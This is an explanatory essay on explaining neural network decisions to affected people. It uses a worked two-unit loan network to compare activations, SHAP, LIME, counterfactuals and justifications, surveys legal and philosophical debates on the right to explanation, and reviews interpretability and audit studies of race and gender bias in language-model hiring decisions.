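# Explaining neural network decisions to the people they affect: technical accounts, usable explanations and redress

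## One refused loan and the different ways to explain it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The concern is older than the field's name, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a component that explained its advice. Human experts supplied MYCIN's rules, whereas most current systems get theirs from machine learning, in which a training procedure extracts a pattern from past cases. Often nobody can put that pattern into words. Neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined in layers, are the best-known example.

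When a network helps to refuse someone a loan, a job or a benefit, that person can ask why, and there are several honest answers. An engineer could describe the calculation unit by unit. A bank clerk could say what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved, and the bank's management could defend its lending policy. Researchers and lawyers disagree about which of these answers the person needs, and in particular about whether describing the network's interior helps. A loan decision simple enough to check by hand illustrates these answers.

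### A network with two hidden units

An applicant who earns €30,000 a year and owes €20,000 asks a lender for a loan. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people and is responsible for those decisions.

A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that a model takes as input. The lender's network uses two features, income (x1) and debt (x2), both in tens of thousands of euros. This applicant has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2.

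Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, its *weights*, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the total through an *activation function*. In the two hidden units, so named because they sit between input and output, this function keeps a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1

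h2 = max(0, x2 − 1) = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1

The first unit measures how far income exceeds debt, the second how far debt exceeds €10,000. The output unit combines them into a score:

z = h1 − h2 − 0.5 = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5

Finally, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the score z into a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives about 0.38, which the lender reads as the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender refuses the loan because 0.38 is below its *threshold* of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. A real bank would require a higher probability of repayment, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.

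In a working network, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but the training procedure sets the weights, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out. A lender could therefore end up with a rule like the one here, which counts debt above €10,000 twice, once in each hidden unit, even though no employee decided that it should.

Real networks are also much larger. The example has nine adjustable numbers, including a weight of zero and a constant of zero. The financial company Revolut has a family of networks with between 10 million and 1 billion. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, trained these networks on 24 billion events from 26 million user records and tested them on credit scoring, among other tasks. The inputs are card payments, trading, taps in an app and account details. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025),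 in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, report that the bank Nubank already uses such a network to predict credit default for every customer in one market, over 100 million people. They add that most credit systems in production still condense transaction histories into handcrafted features and feed them to simpler models such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Several of the studies below examine these older kinds of model. Their findings apply to networks to the extent that the explanation methods do, and many of those methods need only a model's inputs and outputs.

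### Four accounts of one refusal

| Account | What it consists of for this loan | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | h1 = 1, h2 = 1, z = −0.5 | How did the network calculate this output? |
| Feature attribution | Debt −2, income −1, relative to a particular approved applicant | How much did each feature push the score up or down? |
| Counterfactual explanation | With debt of €17,500 or less, the lender would have approved the loan | What would have had to differ for the decision to differ? |
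| Justification | Evidence and reasons for lending by this rule | Why is this a good way to decide? |

The activations give a *technical explanation*, which explains the decision in terms of the model's internal parts, whether weights, units, activations or circuits (groups of connected units). For this loan the explanation is exact and complete, and it is fairly readable only because each unit happens to measure something with a name. Zednik notes that deep networks often learn high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so a person could know every weight and still not know what the network had learned to detect.

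A *feature attribution* scores each feature by how much it raised or lowered the output in one case, without describing the network's units. The most common method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted from cooperative game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from a base value, which is the output expected without any information about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time, measures how the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The base value and the scores add up to the actual output.

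A short version of the calculation replaces the average with a single approved applicant, who has an income of €40,000, debt of €10,000 and a score of 2.5. Changing the income to €30,000 lowers the score to 1.5, and then changing the debt to €20,000 lowers it to −0.5. Income therefore contributes −1 and debt −2. The reverse order gives the same figures here, but in general the order matters because the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. The full calculation therefore averages over the possible orders.

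Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to rely on it more. They assume that it is already settled what to put in a feature's place when it is "absent". Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a different approved customer, who has an income of €50,000 and debt of €15,000. This customer also scores 2.5. The same arithmetic now gives income −2 and debt −1, so the main reason for the refusal changes from debt to income.

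The effect also occurs outside toy networks. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files and looked at an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. They used the same model to compare this applicant's file with two groups. Missed payments were the largest factor when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When it was instead passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, the largest factor was revolving credit use.

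LIME, the other widely used method, approximates the model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many variations of the case, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. Near this applicant, the network's score equals x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5, so if LIME sampled closely enough, it would show that an extra €10,000 of income raises the score by 1 and an extra €10,000 of debt lowers it by 2. These effects hold only for similar cases. Once debt is under €10,000, the second hidden unit outputs zero and debt counts half as much. Ribeiro and colleagues say an explanation should match the model's behaviour around the case, but acknowledge that this does not make it true of the model elsewhere.

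LIME and SHAP can disagree on real data. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares the two methods' overall rankings of features for a credit-risk model. Eight features appear in both top tens, but their order is only weakly correlated, and the feature that LIME ranks first is eleventh under SHAP. A correlation test on eight features has little power, but the disagreement over the top feature is clear without one. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), cites a larger comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An explanation can also depend on how a feature is encoded. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), developers routinely choose between entering age as a whole number and grouping it into decades, but they rarely record the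 choice next to the explanation.

The attributions in both sets of loan scores above are arithmetically correct. But "debt was the main reason" is an incomplete explanation unless it includes whom the applicant was compared with, and applicants seldom learn this.

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to differ. With income fixed at €30,000, the score reaches zero when debt falls to €17,500. Unlike an attribution, this tells the applicant how far away approval was. Martens and colleagues contrast sending a rejected applicant a list of the hundred most important features with telling them only that another $200 of income would have been enough. But the lender would also have approved the applicant earning €30,000 if they had earned €35,000 with the same debt, or €32,000 with a debt of €18,500. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual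 Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that many such statements are true at once, and that somebody has to decide which ones the applicant sees.

All three accounts so far concern the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the world. Paying off €2,500 would turn this refusal into an approval, but it might not make the applicant a safer borrower. That depends on facts about borrowers, which the network may have captured well or badly.

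### Explaining and justifying

Justifying the refusal is a different task from explaining it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes the question of how a system arrived at a prediction from the question of why we should believe the prediction is correct. Justifying the loan decision would require evidence that past borrowers in this position often failed to repay. It would also require reasons for thinking it fair and lawful to count debt above €10,000 twice and to put the threshold where it is. Inspecting h1 and h2 will not provide that evidence or those reasons. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) compares this with a court, where judges are expected to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired.

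Writers use the word "justification" in two ways. Huang and Grote reserve it for the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it might affect. Górski wants a justification for the individual decision, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. A lender can have one without the other. It might have excellent grounds for its rule and still refuse the wrong person because its record of the debt is out of date.

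Researchers also disagree about whether a justification has to include an explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal practice, treats the explanation as one part of the justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) allows a justification to show why a decision is good without describing how anyone reached it. Under this looser usage, a lender could defend a refusal with respectable reasons that played no part in it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns about reasons like these, which sound rational and serve to discourage a challenge.

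### Who asks, and what for

Which account is useful depends on who is asking. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system and uses a loan application as one of its examples. Four audiences matter most here.

Developers want to find faults and improve the model. A developer who thinks the network penalises debt too heavily needs to know that h2 adds the extra penalty and what weight h2 has, so the activations are the right explanation for them. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), a study of how organisations used explanation methods, people debugging models were the most common users. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that researchers often built these methods mainly for inspecting models, which leaves their value to anyone else unclear.

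The deployer's staff have to decide how far to rely on an output in the case before them. The bank employee in Zednik's example needs to know that a figure of 0.794 means high risk, but has little use for the intermediate variables. If an attribution indicates that debt drove the score, the employee can check the debt figure against the file.

A regulator looks for patterns across many applicants, such as whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. An explanation of one applicant's result will rarely settle that. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) treats the regulator's problem as one of verification, because a requirement cannot protect people if nobody can check whether it is met. Its examples, from official checklists for buying AI systems, include testing the data for bias before launch and monitoring outcomes afterwards.

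According to *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the decision subject wants to know whether the treatment was fair and which factors could change the result. Zednik argues that for this purpose people should look "out" at the facts about income and debt that the system responds to, not inside the system. Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that a reason counts as an explanation for a given hearer only if it is relevant to the hearer's purpose, is at least roughly true, and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. "The algorithm said no" fails this test, while "h2 = 1" passes it for the developer but would need a good deal of translation to pass for the applicant.

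A *usable explanation* is an account that lets the decision subject act. The deployer may have reasons to withhold it. Tomsett and colleagues mention a lender's fear that applicants will game a system they understand, and Martens and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can reveal a bank's confidential cut-off.

The applicant might want any of three things. *Recourse* is the set of steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, such as paying off €2,500 and applying again, while accepting the present one as valid. *Contestation* is a challenge to a decision on the ground that it is wrong, perhaps because the applicant never owed €20,000. *Redress* follows a successful challenge or proven harm. The lender reverses the refusal, corrects its records, compensates the applicant and repairs the damage to anyone else the same error affected.

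## The argument that a network's inner workings do not help the person affected

A refused applicant could receive the lender's whole calculation, h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and z = −0.5, and still have no idea what to do about the refusal. Writers in law, philosophy and computer science have given reasons to think that a technical explanation is therefore the wrong thing to give a decision subject. Put together from their work, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

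1. A deployer owes a decision subject an explanation because of what it lets that person understand and do.
2. The person needs to know whether the decision was right, what would change it, and who can put it right.
3. A list of activations contains none of this information.
4. Therefore a deployer that gives the person a technical explanation has not discharged its duty.

In *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, Posner quotes a short version of this argument from Upol Ehsan, a computer scientist who works on explanations for non-experts. Ehsan says of deep, feature-level accounts that "for most lay users, that's not actionable or contestable". Ehsan also says in the article that accountability is impossible without explaining AI, so the dispute is over which explanation people should get. Someone who accepts the argument can still want an auditor to inspect the network on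 the applicant's behalf.

### What an explanation is for

According to the first premise, an explanation is a means to something else. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reach a similar view by considering the time that explaining takes. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new doctors but not experienced ones.

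In their account, society considers a decision-maker obliged to explain when three conditions are met: the decision affects somebody else, there is some value in knowing whether it was a mistake, and there is reason to suspect one. Grounds for suspicion include an input that should not have counted, a baffling outcome, or a decision-maker who stands to gain from deciding badly. The conditions come in degrees, so weaker evidence of a mistake is enough if an injury is serious and easy to put right.

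The condition about value matters most here. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that if there is no recourse for a harm, nothing justifies the resources needed to generate an explanation. They use "recourse" broadly, to include compensation. In their example, a casino has no reason to ask a winning roulette player about their strategy, because it cannot get its money back and knowing the strategy would not help it with the next spin. By this reasoning, an explanation from a lender that never reconsiders a refusal or corrects a record would be worth very little. But it would be odd if a lender could escape the duty to explain by refusing to fix anything. It is more sensible to infer that the lender owes the applicant a remedy as well as an explanation.

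The condition that a person must first suspect a mistake is harder to defend, because it misses mistakes that only an explanation would reveal. An applicant whose file contains the wrong debt has no reason to suspect a mistake until somebody shows them the figure. Robbins (2019) asks in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* how a person who was wrongly refused a loan would know to demand an explanation.

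Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the premise its fullest philosophical defence. She bases the right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. This interest is weighty in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot reasonably avoid. Her example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him, so he could not have avoided it and cannot answer it. Vredenburgh intends the argument to cover opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

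She also warns that an explanation of why the state denied someone benefits cannot get the denial overturned unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process is no use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

If explanations are a means to an end, other means might work better. In the subtitle of *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale call a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for". According to Robbins, they distinguish model-centred explanations, which cover things such as training data and tests for bias, from subject-centred explanations, which identify what in a person's data led to the result. Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that the reasons people give for wanting a right to explanation call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. In *No right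 to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations are sometimes important but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

The law already has remedies that work without explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention American product liability, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. A similar rule could make lenders compensate every applicant they wrongly refuse, regardless of how their networks work, but applicants would still have to find out that the refusal was wrong.

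Vredenburgh considers a related objection, that evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide than an explanation and serves the same purpose. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. That one piece of evidence was enough for the complaint, though no employer had explained anything. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. A layperson who learns that something counted against them usually cannot tell whether it should have, unless somebody also gives the reasons for counting it. This reply is persuasive about individuals acting alone, but less so against Taylor's worry, because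 an explanation may be unavailable even to someone with a good reason for wanting it.

Other philosophers think a deployer can owe an explanation even to people who can do nothing with it. Lazar (2022) argues that an organisation governs people when it uses AI to settle and enforce an institution's rules, and that good results alone do not justify this. The organisation must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and the people who authorise it must be able to find out whether it meets both conditions. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of the result. None of them can prove their appointment, so residents have no reason to obey them, and the town has failed to give them any authority.

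*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view as a duty to the community rather than a duty to help individuals understand their own results. The community needs to know the decision rules and to have evidence that the training data were appropriate, that the process is robust, and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Lazar's main examples are government agencies and social media companies. A bank that scores 100 million customers might belong with them, but a small lender with many competitors probably does not. Explanation is still useful in Lazar's theory because it allows citizens to challenge and eventually replace the people in charge.

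Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, look instead at how the decision-maker decides. They argue that decision-makers owe decision subjects *duties of consideration*, which the use of automated systems sometimes violates. They describe these duties as both epistemic and practical, so the duties concern what the decision-maker knows as well as what it does. On this view, a lender that does not know why its network gives people low scores might wrong even an applicant who never asks for a reason.

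The first premise therefore gives a good reason for explaining decisions. There are other reasons, but they do not support sending people activations. The public would learn nothing from a letter containing h1 and h2 about whether the lending rule is legitimate, and the letter would be poor evidence that the lender had considered the case properly.

### What the applicant needs to know

The second premise lists three needs, which correspond roughly to contestation, recourse and redress. The need to know whether the decision was right covers several questions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) separates objections to the data from objections to the reasoning. The applicant can notice that the debt figure is wrong just by seeing it, but has to know that the lender counts debt above €10,000 twice before objecting to that rule.

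Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a list of their own. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The second premise omits the question about similar cases, which can be the quickest way to an objection. Suppose another applicant earns €20,000 and owes €10,000. This person earns less than the first applicant, but their income exceeds their debt by the same €10,000. The network computes h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and z = 0.5, and the lender approves the loan. The first applicant could reasonably ask why, and the answer is the extra penalty on debt above €10,000.

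A step that would change the decision, such as paying off €2,500, might not make the applicant a safer borrower. Vredenburgh therefore wants people to learn both the relevant rules and what generally causes the outcome those rules are meant to track, which here is repayment.

A clear explanation can be useless to someone without the background to judge it. In the 2019 article, Robbins imagines an applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio contributed to a loan refusal. The applicant may find this interesting, but only someone who knows lending can say whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal. Robbins concludes that the explanation should go to the person using the system, because the purpose of explanation is to keep a human in control of the decision. This assumes that the lender's staff will look as hard for mistakes as the applicant would, although they have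 less reason to do so.

Vredenburgh would instead give decision subjects free experts and advocates. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions on welfare eligibility. People received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. An expert who deals with many such people can also spot patterns that none of them could see alone. In the interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (Stanford HAI, 2020), she suggests that everyone might have a representative with a legal duty to look after their interests in matters of data. This answers much of the worry about lay knowledge, though somebody has to pay for it. It also makes "who can put it right" the applicant's most urgent question, because a person who knows whom to call can get help with the rest.

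Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is warier of relying on experts. Writing about governments, Pamuk argues that disclosing technical details mainly empowers AI specialists from private companies, who become intermediaries accountable to nobody. Counterfactual explanations increase what a person can achieve, but they also increase the decision-maker's power over that person, who has to take the advice on trust. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice was to move house and made no sense to them.

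Pamuk instead proposes justifying the whole system in terms the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that. This would also be of some use to the refused applicant. "Owe €2,500 less" is correct advice, but it doesn't mention the double penalty and treats the refusal as the applicant's problem to solve. The second premise therefore identifies real needs but leaves out the applicant's interest in whether the rule is fair to everyone.

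### What the activations leave out

The loan example confirms most of the third premise. Suppose the lender recorded a debt of €20,000 but the applicant really owes €15,000. With the correct figure, the network would have computed h1 = 1.5, h2 = 0.5 and z = 0.5, and the lender would have approved the loan. The actual activations show exactly how the network turned the false figure into a refusal, but they don't show that the figure was false or which employee can correct it.

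The values h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and z = −0.5 alone are not enough to work out what would change the decision. But a technical explanation can also include the weights, and then anyone willing to do the algebra can find the €17,500 at which the decision changes. This is realistic with nine adjustable numbers but impractical with the 10 million in Revolut's smallest network. The premise is therefore true of activations but slightly too strong for technical explanations in general, because some contain a useful answer that the applicant has no practical way to extract.

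Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explanation from transparency, because an investigator can vary the inputs and watch the output, which is easier than examining the network's inner workings. At an income of €30,000, for example, such a test would show that raising debt from zero to €10,000 lowers this network's score by 1, and that raising it from €10,000 to €20,000 lowers the score by twice as much.

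This requires the deployer to keep the data from each decision so that somebody can rerun the decision later, and to know in advance which concepts people will ask about. Without a record of applicants' ages, for example, nobody can work out which other features are proxies for age.

Vredenburgh draws a similar distinction using the philosopher Kathleen Creel's terms. *Functional* transparency means knowing the general rules that connect inputs to outputs. *Structural* transparency means knowing how the code produces results, and *run* transparency means knowing how the program produced one particular output. Vredenburgh asks only for the general rules and the reasons for them. Her example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal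 or precarious work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without detailed information about their own notice.

One sentence can fully describe the Australian method, but any short description of a large network is an approximation and could mislead the people who rely on it. Vredenburgh acknowledges this. Where the stakes are high and a system allocates harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to meet the rules.

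With these corrections, it still follows that a lender has not done what it should if it sends the applicant only a technical explanation.

### Whether AI is held to a double standard

People cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the reasons people give afterwards notoriously inaccurate. Some philosophers therefore suspect that demanding more of AI is a double standard. London, whose work Buijsman discusses, argues that doctors have often used treatments that work without understanding why, so it is unclear why AI should have to meet a higher standard. A hospital that prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one may leave some patients' diseases undetected.

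This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete technical account from a machine but would accept a few sentences from a loan officer. It supports the argument that a network's activations do not help the person affected, but it is a much weaker reason for explaining nothing. An officer's stated reasons may be incomplete, but as Buijsman says, other people can assess them and disagree. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as humans for the present, partly so that organisations cannot use AI to avoid accountability. Vredenburgh thinks the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict, because existing techniques make explanations easy to produce.

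There are also reasons to hold a network to a stricter standard than an employee. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The head of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Previously, no individual could have done this outside the proper legislative and judicial processes. Similarly, h2 penalises every applicant who owes more than €10,000, whereas a loan officer with an exaggerated fear of debt affects only the applicants that officer sees. Pamuk adds that automation removes the chance to argue one's case to a person. However, the stricter standard is in one respect easier to meet, because a lender can rerun its network on the same file as often as it likes and get the same answer, which it cannot do with an employee.

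### Robbins's stronger claim

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) leaves much less room for better explanations than the argument so far does. It claims that explanations from explainable AI methods such as LIME and SHAP are unlikely to have any ethical value, by which Robbins means that they will not give anyone more autonomy or control.

Robbins first asks whether anyone can check the output. If an algorithm flags a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, and the patient gains nothing from learning which edge pattern caused the flag. Winning shows that a surprising chess move was good, and a bad move harms nobody. But nobody can check whether a hiring system found the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have been better. Robbins discusses loan refusals together with hiring, which is fair because a lender never learns whether the people it refused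 would have repaid.

Robbins thinks explanations fail in these cases, where they look most valuable because the lender's employee needs some basis for accepting or overruling the output. Someone has to evaluate the considerations the network used, which may include combinations of features that stand in for race and that no human could put into words. An explanation method translates these considerations into familiar terms, but nobody can judge the translation without understanding the original. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to the hiring committee.

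The comparison with translation does not hold for every explanation. Anyone with access to the lender's network can enter a debt of €17,500 and see whether it approves the loan. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose measuring explanations this way, by checking whether an explanation and the system still give the same prediction after small changes to the input. The claim that debt was "the main reason" is harder to test because it depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

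Robbins's point about hidden stand-ins for race is stronger, because a correct statement about debt will not reveal them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also take this danger seriously, and argue that developers must be allowed to collect data on race, solely to test whether the system is reconstructing it. This test requires access to many cases, so it cannot be done through an explanation sent to one applicant.

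The 2019 article also contains an argument that Robbins calls a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if a human can tell whether the system's reasons are acceptable. But if humans already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program without machine learning. However, knowing which reasons are acceptable is not always enough to write the program. A lender may know that it can consider income and debt but not race, and still need training to find how much weight income and debt should have. In a footnote to the same article, Robbins also grants that decision subjects should sometimes get explanations for other ethical purposes, such as contesting incorrect decisions or learning what they could change. Those purposes make up most of the second premise, and granting them is hard to reconcile with the later claim that explanations have no ethical value.

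Buijsman argues for requiring explainability, though not in direct reply to the 2025 article. Part of the argument accepts the critics' standard that good outcomes are what matter. An accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes if a person makes the final decision. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when they disagreed with it. In another, professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one.

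It is uncertain whether explanations would solve this. Buijsman concedes that feature scores and counterfactuals produced little or no improvement in most studies, but responds that these methods have not yet made people understand the systems. That may be right, but then the best evidence for explanations comes from a few studies in which researchers tailored them to the task. The argument from correction is stronger, because people who want to dispute the reasoning behind a decision need to know what it was, and accuracy figures do not show this.

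In practice, Buijsman and Robbins agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both hold that the decision is what needs explaining, whoever or whatever makes it. Robbins would keep opaque models away from decisions that require an explanation. Buijsman would let them contribute to such decisions, provided a human can explain the final decision without referring to the models. One of Buijsman's examples, from work by Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically. The system sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI and pays a sizeable portion.

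A lender could do the same. Its network would approve loans but never refuse them, and an employee would assess the remaining applications without seeing the scores. A refused applicant would get that employee's reasons, which would not involve h1 and h2. This would work only if the employee assessed each application afresh, which may be difficult for someone who knows that the network has already approved all the easy cases.

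## When inspecting the network does serve the person affected

The refused applicant may benefit when someone else inspects h1 and h2, even if the applicant never sees them. Suppose an engineer at the lender, or an expert witness in a lawsuit, notices that h2 penalises debt that h1 has already counted. They set h2 to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged and recalculate the score as z = 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is an approval. The refusal therefore depended on h2, and the lender knows which part of the network to change. The applicant only needs to know that the lender found a fault and will reconsider the application.

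Patients benefit in the same way from lab reports that only their doctors read. Specialists might even find the hidden proxies for race that worry Robbins.

Whether they can do so outside a toy network is an empirical question. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, networks that learn to predict text. Employers already use them to screen résumés. Language models usually predict credit risk less well than established models, but lenders may combine the two because language models can extract information from documents (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*).

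### How researchers look inside a network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The work often starts with a search for a particular concept, such as race. Each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every fragment of text, which researchers treat as a vector, or list of numbers. To look for race, they run the model on two sets of applications that differ only in the race the names suggest, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and an application's position along it indicates what the model has inferred about race.

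A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few patterns out of a very long list. Researchers then look at which inputs trigger each pattern and try to name it, so nobody has to choose the concept in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, this worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Tracing a circuit means finding the connected parts of a network that carry out one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an unusually clear example. The network reads Python code in which a variable called "current" starts out as either a set or a string, and must predict whether ".add" or "+=" comes next. The researchers deleted parts of the network until they had the smallest circuit that could still do this well enough. In this circuit, one attention head, a component that copies information from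 one place in the text to another, copies the variable's name to the place where the code created the set. A second head uses the name to find that place and copies the variable's type to the end of the text, where the network makes its prediction.

Choosing between ".add" and "+=" is a much simpler task than choosing whom to interview. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, list simplified tasks and small models among the reasons interpretability has had little practical effect so far.

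Finding a concept or a circuit in a network does not prove that it affected a decision. A network can represent an applicant's race without using it, just as a bank's file can contain a name that no employee considers. Researchers therefore intervene, as the expert did by setting h2 to zero. They add a direction to the activations (*steering*), erase it, or replace it with the value from another case, then check whether the decision changes. If it does, and they changed nothing else, the direction can influence the decision.

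### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide from real résumés whether to interview candidates. They changed the names on each résumé to suggest a different race or gender and compared the models' answers. When a simple prompt told the models not to discriminate, the four open models they tested showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates.

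They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. The warnings against discrimination stayed in the prompt, but gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not eliminate the gaps.

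Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of the open models:

1. On separate, synthetic data, they averaged the activations at each layer for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction, u.
3. They measured where each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b.
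4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If White candidates averaged 4 on the race direction and Black candidates averaged 2, b would be 3. The edit would then move candidates at 4.5 and 1.8 to 3, without changing anything at right angles to u.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was whether an alumni group belonged to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or to Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names from résumés would not have removed this clue. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

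An earlier study, Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), had less success. It used fictional applicants and two much smaller models. The racial bias of one of them, Gemma 2B, more than doubled in hiring decisions when the prompt told it not to discriminate. Nguyen and Tan then copied parts of the activations from one applicant's run into another's to find the part that changed the decision as if the names had been swapped. Averaging this part across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57 per cent, but the method could fail when the prompt format changed. An employer would therefore need to test such an edit on its own prompts.

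*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any model in its hiring task.

### What tests from the outside find

Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by comparing decisions on paired résumés, and needed access to the activations only to remove it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test and ran it on résumés from the same dataset. A language model reads 30 of the inputs and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, it then writes two versions of each application, one emphasising the attribute and one playing it down or removing it, and a statistical test compares the decisions.

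This test found the race and gender effects again without access to the models' internals. It also found that one of the seven models preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. The differences, at 3 to 5 points, were smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps because the models had to reason before answering. So at least on this task, an outside auditor could have found the improper influence even in a closed commercial model. The method's main weakness is that it can test only attributes that a person or a model has suggested.

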